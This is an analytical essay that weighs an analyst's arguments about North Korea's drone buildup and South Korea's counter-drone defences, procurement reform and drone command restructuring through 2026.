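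Yang infers that production methods and operating experience are flowing back to North Korea. Kyrylo Budanov, then head of Ukraine's military intelligence, gave some support for this in June 2025, when he said Russia was helping North Korea build two long-range attack drones based on the Shahed. But Budanov was speaking for a country at war with both. Assembly work also teaches only part of what a drone industry needs, since workers don't learn to make the chips inside the airframes.

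Yang sees these ties as forming a supply network among the four CRINK countries. Iran contributes drone designs, Russia contributes combat data and doctrine, China supplies electronics and factory equipment, and North Korea adds cheap labor and an economy organized for mobilization. Experience from the front improves the next design, which the factories build and send back to the front. He thinks this could make North Korea one of the world's largest producers of expendable military drones, building hundreds of thousands or even millions a year.

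He cites no source for the network as a whole. The links he describes mostly run through Russia, which uses Iranian designs, Chinese parts and North Korean workers to supply its own war. Even the Iranian technology Budanov described was reaching Pyongyang through Moscow. This looks more like a Russian supply chain with three partners than a system all four countries share. To match Yang's forecast, North Korea would need its own steady supply of parts. Bruce Bennett, a defense analyst at the RAND Corporation, doubts this will be easy. In Korea Daily's *Not just nukes*, he asks how many drones the North can afford when sanctions cover much of the electronics.

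Evidence on drone production inside North Korea is thin. SI Analytics' *Additional Small Kamikaze Drone Launch Pads Installed for Large-Scale Demonstration* (2026) reports new launch pads for small attack drones at Panghyon Airfield in August. The company, which sells satellite analysis, also expects North Korea to set up mass production of small FPV drones. The launch pads are evidence of preparations for a demonstration but don't show how many drones North Korea is making.

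### Drones first, tanks last

Yang's best evidence of a change in doctrine is a combined infantry and tank exercise in March 2026. North Korea's party newspaper covered it, and Yang describes an attack in three stages:

1. One-way attack drones find and strike command posts, anti-tank positions and air defenses.
2. Anti-tank missiles, which cost more, destroy what the drones have missed.
3. Tanks advance through the gap.

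In older Soviet-style attacks, artillery prepared the way and tanks led the breakthrough. Yang concludes that North Korea has made drones its main striking force and kept tanks to finish the battle. He calls this a "North Korean drone kill chain" because the same drone can find and hit a target, which removes the delay between the two steps.

He finds the same idea in North Korea's new tank, the Chonma-20. It has thicker armor on top, where FPV drones strike, and no longer carries the anti-tank missile launchers of earlier models. But Soo-Hyang Choi (2026) reports in Bloomberg's *Kim Jong Un and Daughter Unveil New Tank to Repel Drones* that North Korea spent seven years developing its new battle tanks. If these are the same tanks, the project began before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, so the war may explain the roof armor but not the whole design.

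The exercise supports a narrower conclusion than Yang's, because it shows only an order of attack that the leadership wanted people to see. No enemy was jamming the drones, and one staged attack can't establish how the rest of the army would fight. The training that Corrado and colleagues describe makes Yang's reading more credible, since it suggests that several parts of the armed forces are working on drones at once.

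### How much AI is in the drones?

According to Yang, Kim Jong Un watched a test of attack drones in August 2024 and said North Korea would introduce AI drones. *Kim Jong Un oversees tests of AI suicide drones* (Sobhan, 2025) reports further tests in March 2025. In September 2025, Kim called the development of AI and core drone technology a "top-priority and important task", according to 38 North's *Current Status of North Korea's Drone Program* (2025). Yang takes such statements to mean that North Korea is trying to automate both the decision and the strike.

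"AI" could describe very different machines. In a simple version, a person chooses the target and software keeps the drone pointed at it for the last few seconds, when jamming may cut the link. In an advanced version, the drone searches an area and picks a target by itself, which would make it an autonomous weapon. After the September 2025 test, state media released clear footage of drones hitting models of American armored vehicles. Viewers can't tell from such footage which version was used, or whether a human pilot flew the drone all the way in.

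Analysts who spoke to Korea Daily disagreed about how autonomous the drones were. Yu Yong-weon, a South Korean lawmaker on the parliamentary defense committee, thought they probably had rudimentary AI that learns the shapes of targets. Hong Min of the Korea Institute for National Unification thought an upgrade had made fully autonomous strikes possible, and took it as a sign of Russian help. Bennett said it was unclear to what extent people had piloted the drones. Russia does have technology that could help. Corrado and colleagues mention reports of a Shahed variant with an Nvidia processor that compares its camera images with stored models, but do not show that North Korea has it.

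Yang concedes in his Korean text that it is unclear whether North Korea has built advanced autonomous weapons, and in his English summary that it is uncertain whether the North can field them in the near future. He insists only that it is moving toward them. His wider argument doesn't depend on the North already having such weapons, because human pilots could fly the FPV drones in the March exercise, and a long-range drone can reach an air base by flying to fixed coordinates.

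### The attack Yang expects

Yang expects drones to open a North Korean offensive. At the front, thousands of FPV and other short-range drones would attack guard posts, anti-tank positions, artillery observers, armored assembly areas, radars, and division and corps headquarters. They would create a Ukrainian-style zone on the South Korean side of the border where reinforcements could not get in, the wounded could not get out, and engineers could not repair roads. Anti-tank missiles and long-range artillery would hit what was left, and tanks would then push through on a few narrow routes.

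Against targets farther to the rear, North Korea would launch hundreds of long-range drones and large rockets in repeated waves, perhaps for weeks, to use up South Korea's PAC-3 and domestically made Cheongung-II interceptors. It would then fire a smaller number of ballistic and cruise missiles at runways, fuel and ammunition at the Osan, Cheongju and Gunsan air bases, and at command centers in Seoul, Pyeongtaek and Gyeryongdae. Pyeongtaek is the main hub of US forces in Korea, and Gyeryongdae houses the headquarters of the South Korean services.

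The second half of this forecast is more convincing. North Korea already has the rockets and missiles, the targets don't move, and Iran has shown that a country under heavy attack can keep sending drones. But the drones would give some warning. At the 185 kilometers per hour that Nah gives for a Shahed, a drone would take about 32 minutes to fly each 100 kilometers, enough time for some aircraft to leave a base.

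The breakthrough at the front is harder to believe. If drones make it nearly impossible to move near the border, North Korean tanks would find it just as hard to cross. In Ukraine, drones on both sides have created a zone that neither can easily enter. Yang's scenario would work only if South Korea couldn't field enough drones of its own, which is what he fears. The North would also need far more drones than an opening salvo. Ukraine's 4 million drones in 2025 come to about 11,000 a day, and although Korea's front is much shorter, a few thousand would not maintain such a zone for long.

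### The October 2026 exhibition

North Korea displayed many of these weapons on October 29, 2026, nearly four months after Yang's English summary appeared. South Korea's Unification Ministry said the event was the North's first exhibition devoted entirely to drones, according to ABC News' *North Korea's Kim calls for rapid expansion of drone technology* (2026). Kim called for "absolute superiority" in the field and again made AI a priority. State media showed racks of small attack drones and what analysts took to be a stealth drone. Analysts also said mock targets resembled South Korean K9 howitzers, American Abrams tanks and radar vehicles.

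The choice of targets fits Yang's forecast quite closely. Cho Chae-won (2026) reported for the *Segye Ilbo*, in *무인기·600㎜ 방사포 과시… 北 자폭드론, 韓 모형 GP 때렸다*, that one drone struck a mock South Korean guard post. The North also fired cruise missiles and 600-millimeter rockets, so it used all the main elements of mixed fires. Those rockets can carry nuclear warheads, according to Lee Jong-yun (2026) in *北 김정은 "힘이 곧 평화" 드론 공습 참관*. This would make a real mixed attack more dangerous than Iran's, because the defender would not know which rockets, if any, were nuclear.

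Outsiders could confirm only part of the event. South Korea's military detected about ten launches, including short-range ballistic missiles, but the pictures of the drones came from the North Korean government, which kept independent journalists away. Newdick and Rogoway (2026), in *Highlights From North Korea's Drone-A-Palooza*, call the stealth drone "very aspirational", and Park Su-chan, the *Segye Ilbo*'s military reporter, questions whether the North's technology is ready for real operations. Lim Eul-chul of Kyungnam University thought Pyongyang also wanted the show to shut off any prospect of talks with Seoul.

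Some South Koreans began to say that the North had pulled ahead in drones. Oh Dong-ryong (2026) disputes this in *北 '드론 30종'의 허와 실* ("Truth and Illusion in the North's 30 Types of Drone"). Thirty types show variety, but Yang's argument depends on how many drones of each type the North can build and replace. In November, South Korea's defense minister, Kang Shin-chul, told a parliamentary committee that the South still had the upper hand in conventional forces but that the North was closing the gap in science and technology (Park 2026, *ROK military has upper hand but North Korea is closing gap*).

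## South Korea's drone defenses and Yang's proposals for reform

On December 26, 2022, five North Korean reconnaissance drones, each about two meters long, crossed into South Korea. One reached Seoul and entered the no-fly zone around the presidential office. The South Korean military sent up fighter jets and attack helicopters but shot down none of the drones. One helicopter fired about 100 rounds near Ganghwa Island, and a light attack aircraft crashed after takeoff. The military at first denied that any drone had entered the no-fly zone and admitted it only on January 4, according to DW's *North Korea drones trigger political blame game in South*.

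### Why the defenses failed

Kang Shin-chul, then director of operations at the Joint Chiefs of Staff, acknowledged that the military could not detect and strike surveillance drones with wingspans under three meters, according to Air Force Times' *How South Korea plans to buoy its counter drone capabilities* (2023). Small drones reflect less of a radar's signal, and the radar's range depends on the fourth root of how strongly the target reflects. If a small drone reflects a thousandth as much as a fighter, a radar that detects the fighter at 200 kilometers would detect the drone at about 36 kilometers. A drone flying at 150 kilometers per hour covers that distance in about 14 minutes. Hills and buildings can hide a low-flying drone for even longer.

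Operators must also identify what they detect. The day after the incursion, the military scrambled aircraft against what turned out to be a flock of birds. Shin Jong-woo, an analyst at the Korea Defense and Security Forum, thought slow identification was one of the main reasons the military missed its chance to fire before the drones reached populated areas, where falling debris could have hurt people.

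Better radar would have solved only part of the problem. 38 North's *How to Respond to the New North Korean Threat From UAVs* (2023) describes an air defense system divided among the services, where the army's operational command failed to pass information about the drones to other commands. It adds that the country's missile defense sensors and interceptors cannot easily be adapted to small drones. The military raised its highest alert at about 4 p.m., too late to track the drones, according to a Korea Herald editorial that Asia News Network republished as *North Korean drone infiltration reveals holes in South Korea's capabilities* (2022).

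### What Yang said then and says now

Yang commented the next day in a Korea Herald report, *N.Korean drone infiltration leaves military's capabilities in question* (2022), carried by the portal Daum. He said the military had neither the equipment nor the tactics to hit small drones precisely, a task he compared to counterterrorism. He wanted the military to start with the counterterrorism capabilities that it, the police and private companies already had. He also showed some sympathy for the military's priorities, saying it had put counter-drone projects "on the back burner" because of North Korea's nuclear weapons and missiles, and that miniature drones "have little military utility".

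By December 2024, Yang considered manned-unmanned teaming (combining crewed units with drones or robots) unavoidable, though he still cautioned that drones were not all-powerful. In a March 2026 column that did not mention his earlier judgment, he cited the 2022 flights as proof that the country's air defenses were vulnerable and called for cheap, layered defenses without delay.

The two views are compatible. Five unarmed drones could do little damage, and the war in Ukraine has since shown what very large numbers of armed ones can do. But the 2022 case supports only part of his argument. The military struggled to find and identify a few drones, but it hardly fired, so the incident did not test whether it would run out of interceptors.

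The defense ministry planned to spend 560 billion won (about $441 million) on counter-drone systems over five years, or 112 billion won a year. The 2023 budget gave about 5.3 trillion won, 47 times that annual amount, to the system for countering North Korea's nuclear weapons and missiles. According to 38 North, some analysts thought South Korea was overreacting to drones. They argued that Pyongyang wanted to draw the South's money and forces toward drones while missiles and nuclear weapons remained the greater threat. The budget gives this argument little support, but the argument has more force against the much larger effort Yang now wants.

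### Defense Innovation 4.0

Nearly three months before the incursion, Yang had assessed Defense Innovation 4.0, the Yoon Suk-yeol government's plan for a military built around AI and unmanned systems. South Korean presidents serve a single five-year term, and most have announced their own defense reform. A new weapon takes about ten years to reach the troops, so each government mostly fields equipment that its predecessors chose.

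Yang thought this plan could outlast the government because the shortage of soldiers would continue. An earlier reform had aimed to shrink the armed forces from 690,000 to about 500,000. In December 2022, Yang wrote that by the 2040s the country would struggle to keep even 350,000, even with conscription. His estimate is plausible. If all of the roughly 130,000 men he expects to be available each year by 2038 served for 18 months, there would be about 195,000 conscripts at any one time, and career soldiers would have to make up the rest. The previous government, under Moon Jae-in, had already begun planning for manned-unmanned teaming because of the shortage, so the idea was not tied to one party. Yang advised setting goals that Yoon's government could reach while still in office, to prove that the direction was right.

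The defense ministry's roadmap for AI had three stages:

1. By 2023, early autonomy: AI analyzes images and other intelligence for surveillance systems.
2. By 2027, semi-autonomy: unmanned combat vehicles and boats combine recognition with judgment.
3. From 2028, full autonomy: machines add the ability to decide.

The Korean word for that last ability, 결심, is the same one Yang uses for the "decision" in decision-centric warfare, and he reserves that decision for a human commander. He presents the roadmap favorably without addressing this conflict. The roadmap would fit his rule if machines decided only how to carry out an order. For example, a robot sent to guard a road might choose where to stop and which way to face. But the roadmap as Yang describes it does not rule out the robot also choosing when to open fire, in which case a person would have commanded the mission but not the killing.

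Yoon declared martial law in December 2024 and lost office the following April. The plan's central idea outlasted his presidency, as Yang had expected. *Recon, suicide drones spot targets, strike in Army's future warfare drill* (Bahk, 2026) describes an October 2026 army exercise in which reconnaissance drones sent live video to a command post, AI helped with targeting, and mortars and one-way attack drones struck. Unmanned systems also cleared mines and carried supplies. Army leaders said they wanted unmanned equipment supported by human command and control, which is closer to Yang's rule than to "full autonomy". They also said they still had too few operators and had to get the systems to work together. Those problems belong to the second stage, so the third is unlikely to arrive on schedule.

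### Platforms, procurement and industry

Yang's main complaint in his 2026 work is that South Korea's military still thinks of reform as buying platforms, meaning individual aircraft, vehicles and ships. In his May column, he says it mostly adds some AI functions to the kinds of equipment it already has, and so risks operating future equipment in the old way. He counts about 1,200 South Korean drones, many of them for reconnaissance, compared with about 12,000 American and 5,000 Chinese ones. By his own reasoning, though, these totals matter less than how quickly each country could replace its losses.

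He also objects to procurement rules that assume years of testing before mass production, because military software now changes in weeks or months. There was evidence of slow procurement well before 2026. In *The Ministry of National Defense's Drone Measures with Low Success Rate* (2022), the military reporter Yang Nak-gyu (not Yang Uk) found that the laser weapon the ministry promised after the incursion was the same one it had promised in 2017. Of 30 projects in a fast-track buying program, only 14 had reached the military within six months.

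The ministry now largely agrees. One official called the present system too rigid for technologies that evolve within weeks and wanted to field equipment first, then upgrade it based on experience (Bahk, 2026, *Korea launches joint drone headquarters*). The ministry is seeking a separate law for faster purchases and a buying system modeled on Blue UAS, the Pentagon's list of commercial drones already vetted for military buyers. Less testing means more failures, which an army can accept in a $1,000 reconnaissance drone. Failures are harder to accept in an autonomous weapon, which might attack the wrong people.

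Yang says restrictions on military data, too few test sites and complicated certification keep start-ups out of defense work. He is probably right, but opening the data to many small companies would also give an enemy more ways to poison it. The military would need secure places where developers can use the data without taking it away.

His explanation for the weak drone industry is less convincing. From the mid-2000s until 2020, South Korea reserved military drones for small and medium-sized companies. Yang argues that this shut out the large firms that could have organized mass production, while small orders kept the eligible companies from growing. Yet he wrote in a 2024 column that Ukraine had more than 200 drone manufacturers, and the American companies he holds up as models include Anduril and Shield AI, which began as start-ups. The restriction ended six years ago, and he concedes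 that the industry still has not taken off. The shortage of orders probably did more harm than the size of the companies.

The government is now trying both remedies. Yang reports a plan to create 2 trillion won of demand for drones over five years. The state has also lent Korean Air $830 million to develop and produce uncrewed aircraft and "future air mobility" systems, according to Aviation Week's *South Korea Backs Korean Air's Uncrewed Aircraft Expansion Plans* (2026). The loan shows that large firms are welcome, but it does not mean that they will build cheap drones.

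### 500,000 drone warriors

Yang's harshest criticism is of the plan to train 500,000 "drone warriors". He says it teaches soldiers to fly training drones without explaining how they would use drones in battle, and that Korean manufacturers cannot easily supply even the training drones. He argues that more operators and equipment will not create a drone force unless the military knows what it wants them to do.

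The ministry replies that 500,000 is the size of the armed forces, not a number of drones. It wants every service member to operate a drone as readily as a personal firearm. Bahk reports plans for about 11,000 training drones in 2026 and around 60,000 by 2029, roughly one per squad, along with more than 20,000 cheap expendable drones for reconnaissance and attack. AsiaOne's *South Korea to train 500,000 'drone warriors' to counter North Korea* (2026) gives a total of 110,000 drones by 2029, which presumably includes other types, since Bahk's two categories add up to only about 80,000.

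Mass training could help the army replace drone pilots if it loses many of them, a benefit Yang doesn't mention. The October exercise suggests that the army is already short of operators, and basic flying lessons would at least show who is good at it. But steering a training drone around a field is much easier than hitting a moving truck while the enemy jams the signal, and conscripts leave after about a year and a half.

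The number of expendable drones supports Yang's criticism better than the training plan does. If South Korea used drones as fast as Ukraine obtained them in 2025, its 20,000 would last less than two days. At a tenth of that rate, they would last less than three weeks.

### The end of the Drone Operations Command

The Yoon government set up the Drone Operations Command in September 2023, after the incursion. The command had its own units and concentrated on strikes, while the armed services used drones mainly for surveillance. It later became part of a political scandal, in which prosecutors accused Yoon of having drones flown over Pyongyang in October 2024 to provoke a crisis that would justify martial law.

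By January 2026, the defense ministry had received a recommendation to abolish the command. In March Yang asked the government to reconsider. He accepted the case for efficiency but thought it unwise to weaken the one organization in charge of drones just as they were becoming more important. In his May brief, he wrote that political pressure after the Pyongyang case had greatly inhibited the military's drone operations.

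The government went ahead and replaced the command with the Defense Drone Headquarters on November 1, 2026, according to Bahk (2026), in *Korea replaces drone command with smaller, specialized headquarters*. Some English reports call the new body the Defense Drone Agency. It has 100 staff, down from the command's 280 or so, and commands no combat units. It plans what drones the military needs, tests technology and helps to speed up purchases. The old command's units are moving to the army, air force and marines, each of which will handle both reconnaissance and strikes. Park (2026), in *Seoul launches new drone development agency to counter North Korean advances*, notes that the headquarters opened only days after North Korea's drone exhibition, but the ministry had announced the change in June.

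Officials say drone strikes work better when the same forces also control artillery and aircraft. They point out that Ukraine began with specialized drone units and then spread drones through its divisions, brigades and battalions. Their argument is close to Yang's theory of K-mosaic warfare, in which the boundaries between services matter little. His defense of a central command fits that theory poorly, unless he mainly wanted one body responsible for doctrine and purchasing. The new headquarters keeps much of that responsibility.

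The headquarters has limited authority, however. *Korea swaps drone command for smaller agency focused on development, procurement* (Bahk, 2026) reports that the Joint Chiefs have the final say over requirements. In *드론본부가 '옥상옥' 되는 순간, 드론전은 진다* (2026), Oh Dong-ryong warns that the headquarters could become a redundant layer and notes that the ministry is paying for the change out of the old command's budget. The services could also repeat their failure of 2022, when they did not share what they knew. If the Joint Chiefs do not integrate the services' operations, as they are supposed to, South Korea will have three or four separate drone forces.

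### What "drone security" means

Yang wants to replace the focus on platforms with "drone security" (드론 안보). He defines it as a country's ability to link detection, decision and strike in real time through drones, and to keep or restore that link despite losses and enemy interference. It has four parts:

1. drones and counter-drone systems
2. production and supply chains
3. data and communications networks
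4. command and control, with AI to support decisions

Suppose a brigade watches a valley with ten drones and loses four in a morning. It needs spares to launch, a factory to replace those spares, radio frequencies the enemy has not jammed, and software that shifts the surviving drones to cover the gap. Spare drones will not help if they cannot send back pictures. The weakest of the four parts limits the rest, because they are not interchangeable like the tiles of mosaic warfare. Yang considers frequencies reserved for drones the hardest thing to secure, and securing them is a job for civilian regulators as much as for the military.

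The concept of drone security explains why buying more drones may achieve little, and why Yang thinks separate policies for drones and counter-drone systems waste a shared industrial base. But Yang sets no standard for when a government has enough, such as how quickly a unit should be able to strike again after losing half its drones. Without one, a ministry could relabel its existing programs as drone security and declare success.

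### Layered defenses and wartime production

Yang wants cheap interceptors, interceptor drones, lasers, jamming and an AI detection network to work as one system, so that the military does not use scarce missiles on cheap drones. The idea is sound, provided the network detects the incoming drones. If 100 drones attack and each of three layers stops 70 percent of those that reach it, fewer than three get through. But if the network misses 20 of them, at least 20 get through, however many layers there are. Detection and identification were the problems in 2022, so they should be funded before more weapons. Yang also wants to integrate domestic defenses, which are now divided among the military, the police and local governments. This would address the delays in 2022 at much lower cost than new lasers.

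Yang also wants factories that can mass-produce drones during a war. The government's 2 trillion won is a start, but even if it all went on FPV drones at about $1,000 each, it would buy some 1.4 million over five years, about a third of what Ukraine obtained in 2025 alone. Buying them all now would be wasteful, since the enemy may learn to jam them within months. It would be better to pay factories for steady small orders and for the capacity to expand. Yang does not estimate what that would cost, or say what the military should give up to pay for it. South Korean factories would also be within range of North Korean missiles.

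Yang says South Korea relies heavily on China for key drone materials and components, and that a crisis could make mass production impossible. He wants domestic motors, batteries, sensors and communications modules. Batteries are the easiest of these to make domestically because South Korea already has large manufacturers. The government also plans common standards for small drone batteries, compatible with American ones in size and performance, according to The Korea Herald's *S. Korea to set standards for small drone batteries to boost compatibility* (2026). Motors are harder because China dominates production of the magnets inside them. Domestic parts will probably cost more at first, a drawback for expendable drones, which are useful because they are cheap. Stockpiling the few parts that only China makes in quantity might be cheaper than making everything at home.

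### Cooperation with the United States and Japan

Yang does not believe South Korea can complete a drone supply chain alone. He would put drones on the agenda of the annual meeting of the South Korean and American defense ministers, then bring in Japan. In his June column, he proposes that South Korea make short-range attack drones, Japan make naval drones and key components, and the United States supply AI for autonomous operation. The three would share standards and guarantee one another's production in a crisis. The United States and Japan have already begun planning to produce American-designed drones in Japan.

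Orta (2026), in *Iran's Asymmetric Drone Warfare*, similarly argues for a US-South Korean "drone alliance", with joint research and more resilient supplies of parts. But Yang's division of labor has the same weakness he finds in the kill chain. If only Japan makes a component and the shipping stops, Korean assembly lines stop too. In a war over Taiwan, all three countries might need the same parts at once. Yang's own argument for the kill web suggests that the allies should duplicate some of each other's production, even though specializing is cheaper.

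### Intelligence agencies and civilian control

Yang proposes two jobs for intelligence agencies, with very different risks. The first, which few people would object to, is to check supply chains, look for security holes in foreign drones, and follow technical cooperation among North Korea, China and Russia. The second is to help develop drones, because the agencies can plan and spend more flexibly than the military. He cites American agencies' contribution to drones for intelligence collection and covert operations.

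That flexibility comes partly from secrecy, which makes it harder for elected officials to find out what a program is for. The Pyongyang flights are a warning of this risk. Kwon Yoon-hee (2026) calls them a pretext for martial law in the headline of a *Seoul Shinmun* article, *계엄 명분 '평양 무인기' 드작사 해체*. Yang discusses the case only as a source of political pressure on the military. He does not say who should approve a covert flight over North Korea or how the National Assembly would learn of it.

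Even an openly acknowledged flight can violate the armistice. South Korea responded to the 2022 incursion by sending drones into the North, and the United Nations Command, which oversees the armistice, found that both sides had violated it. Orta wants Seoul and Washington to agree in advance on which drone activities would count as escalation. That would help prevent a hasty response to the North, but preventing a president from misusing drones would take a domestic rule, such as requiring written authorization for every cross-border flight and prompt notice to a parliamentary committee.
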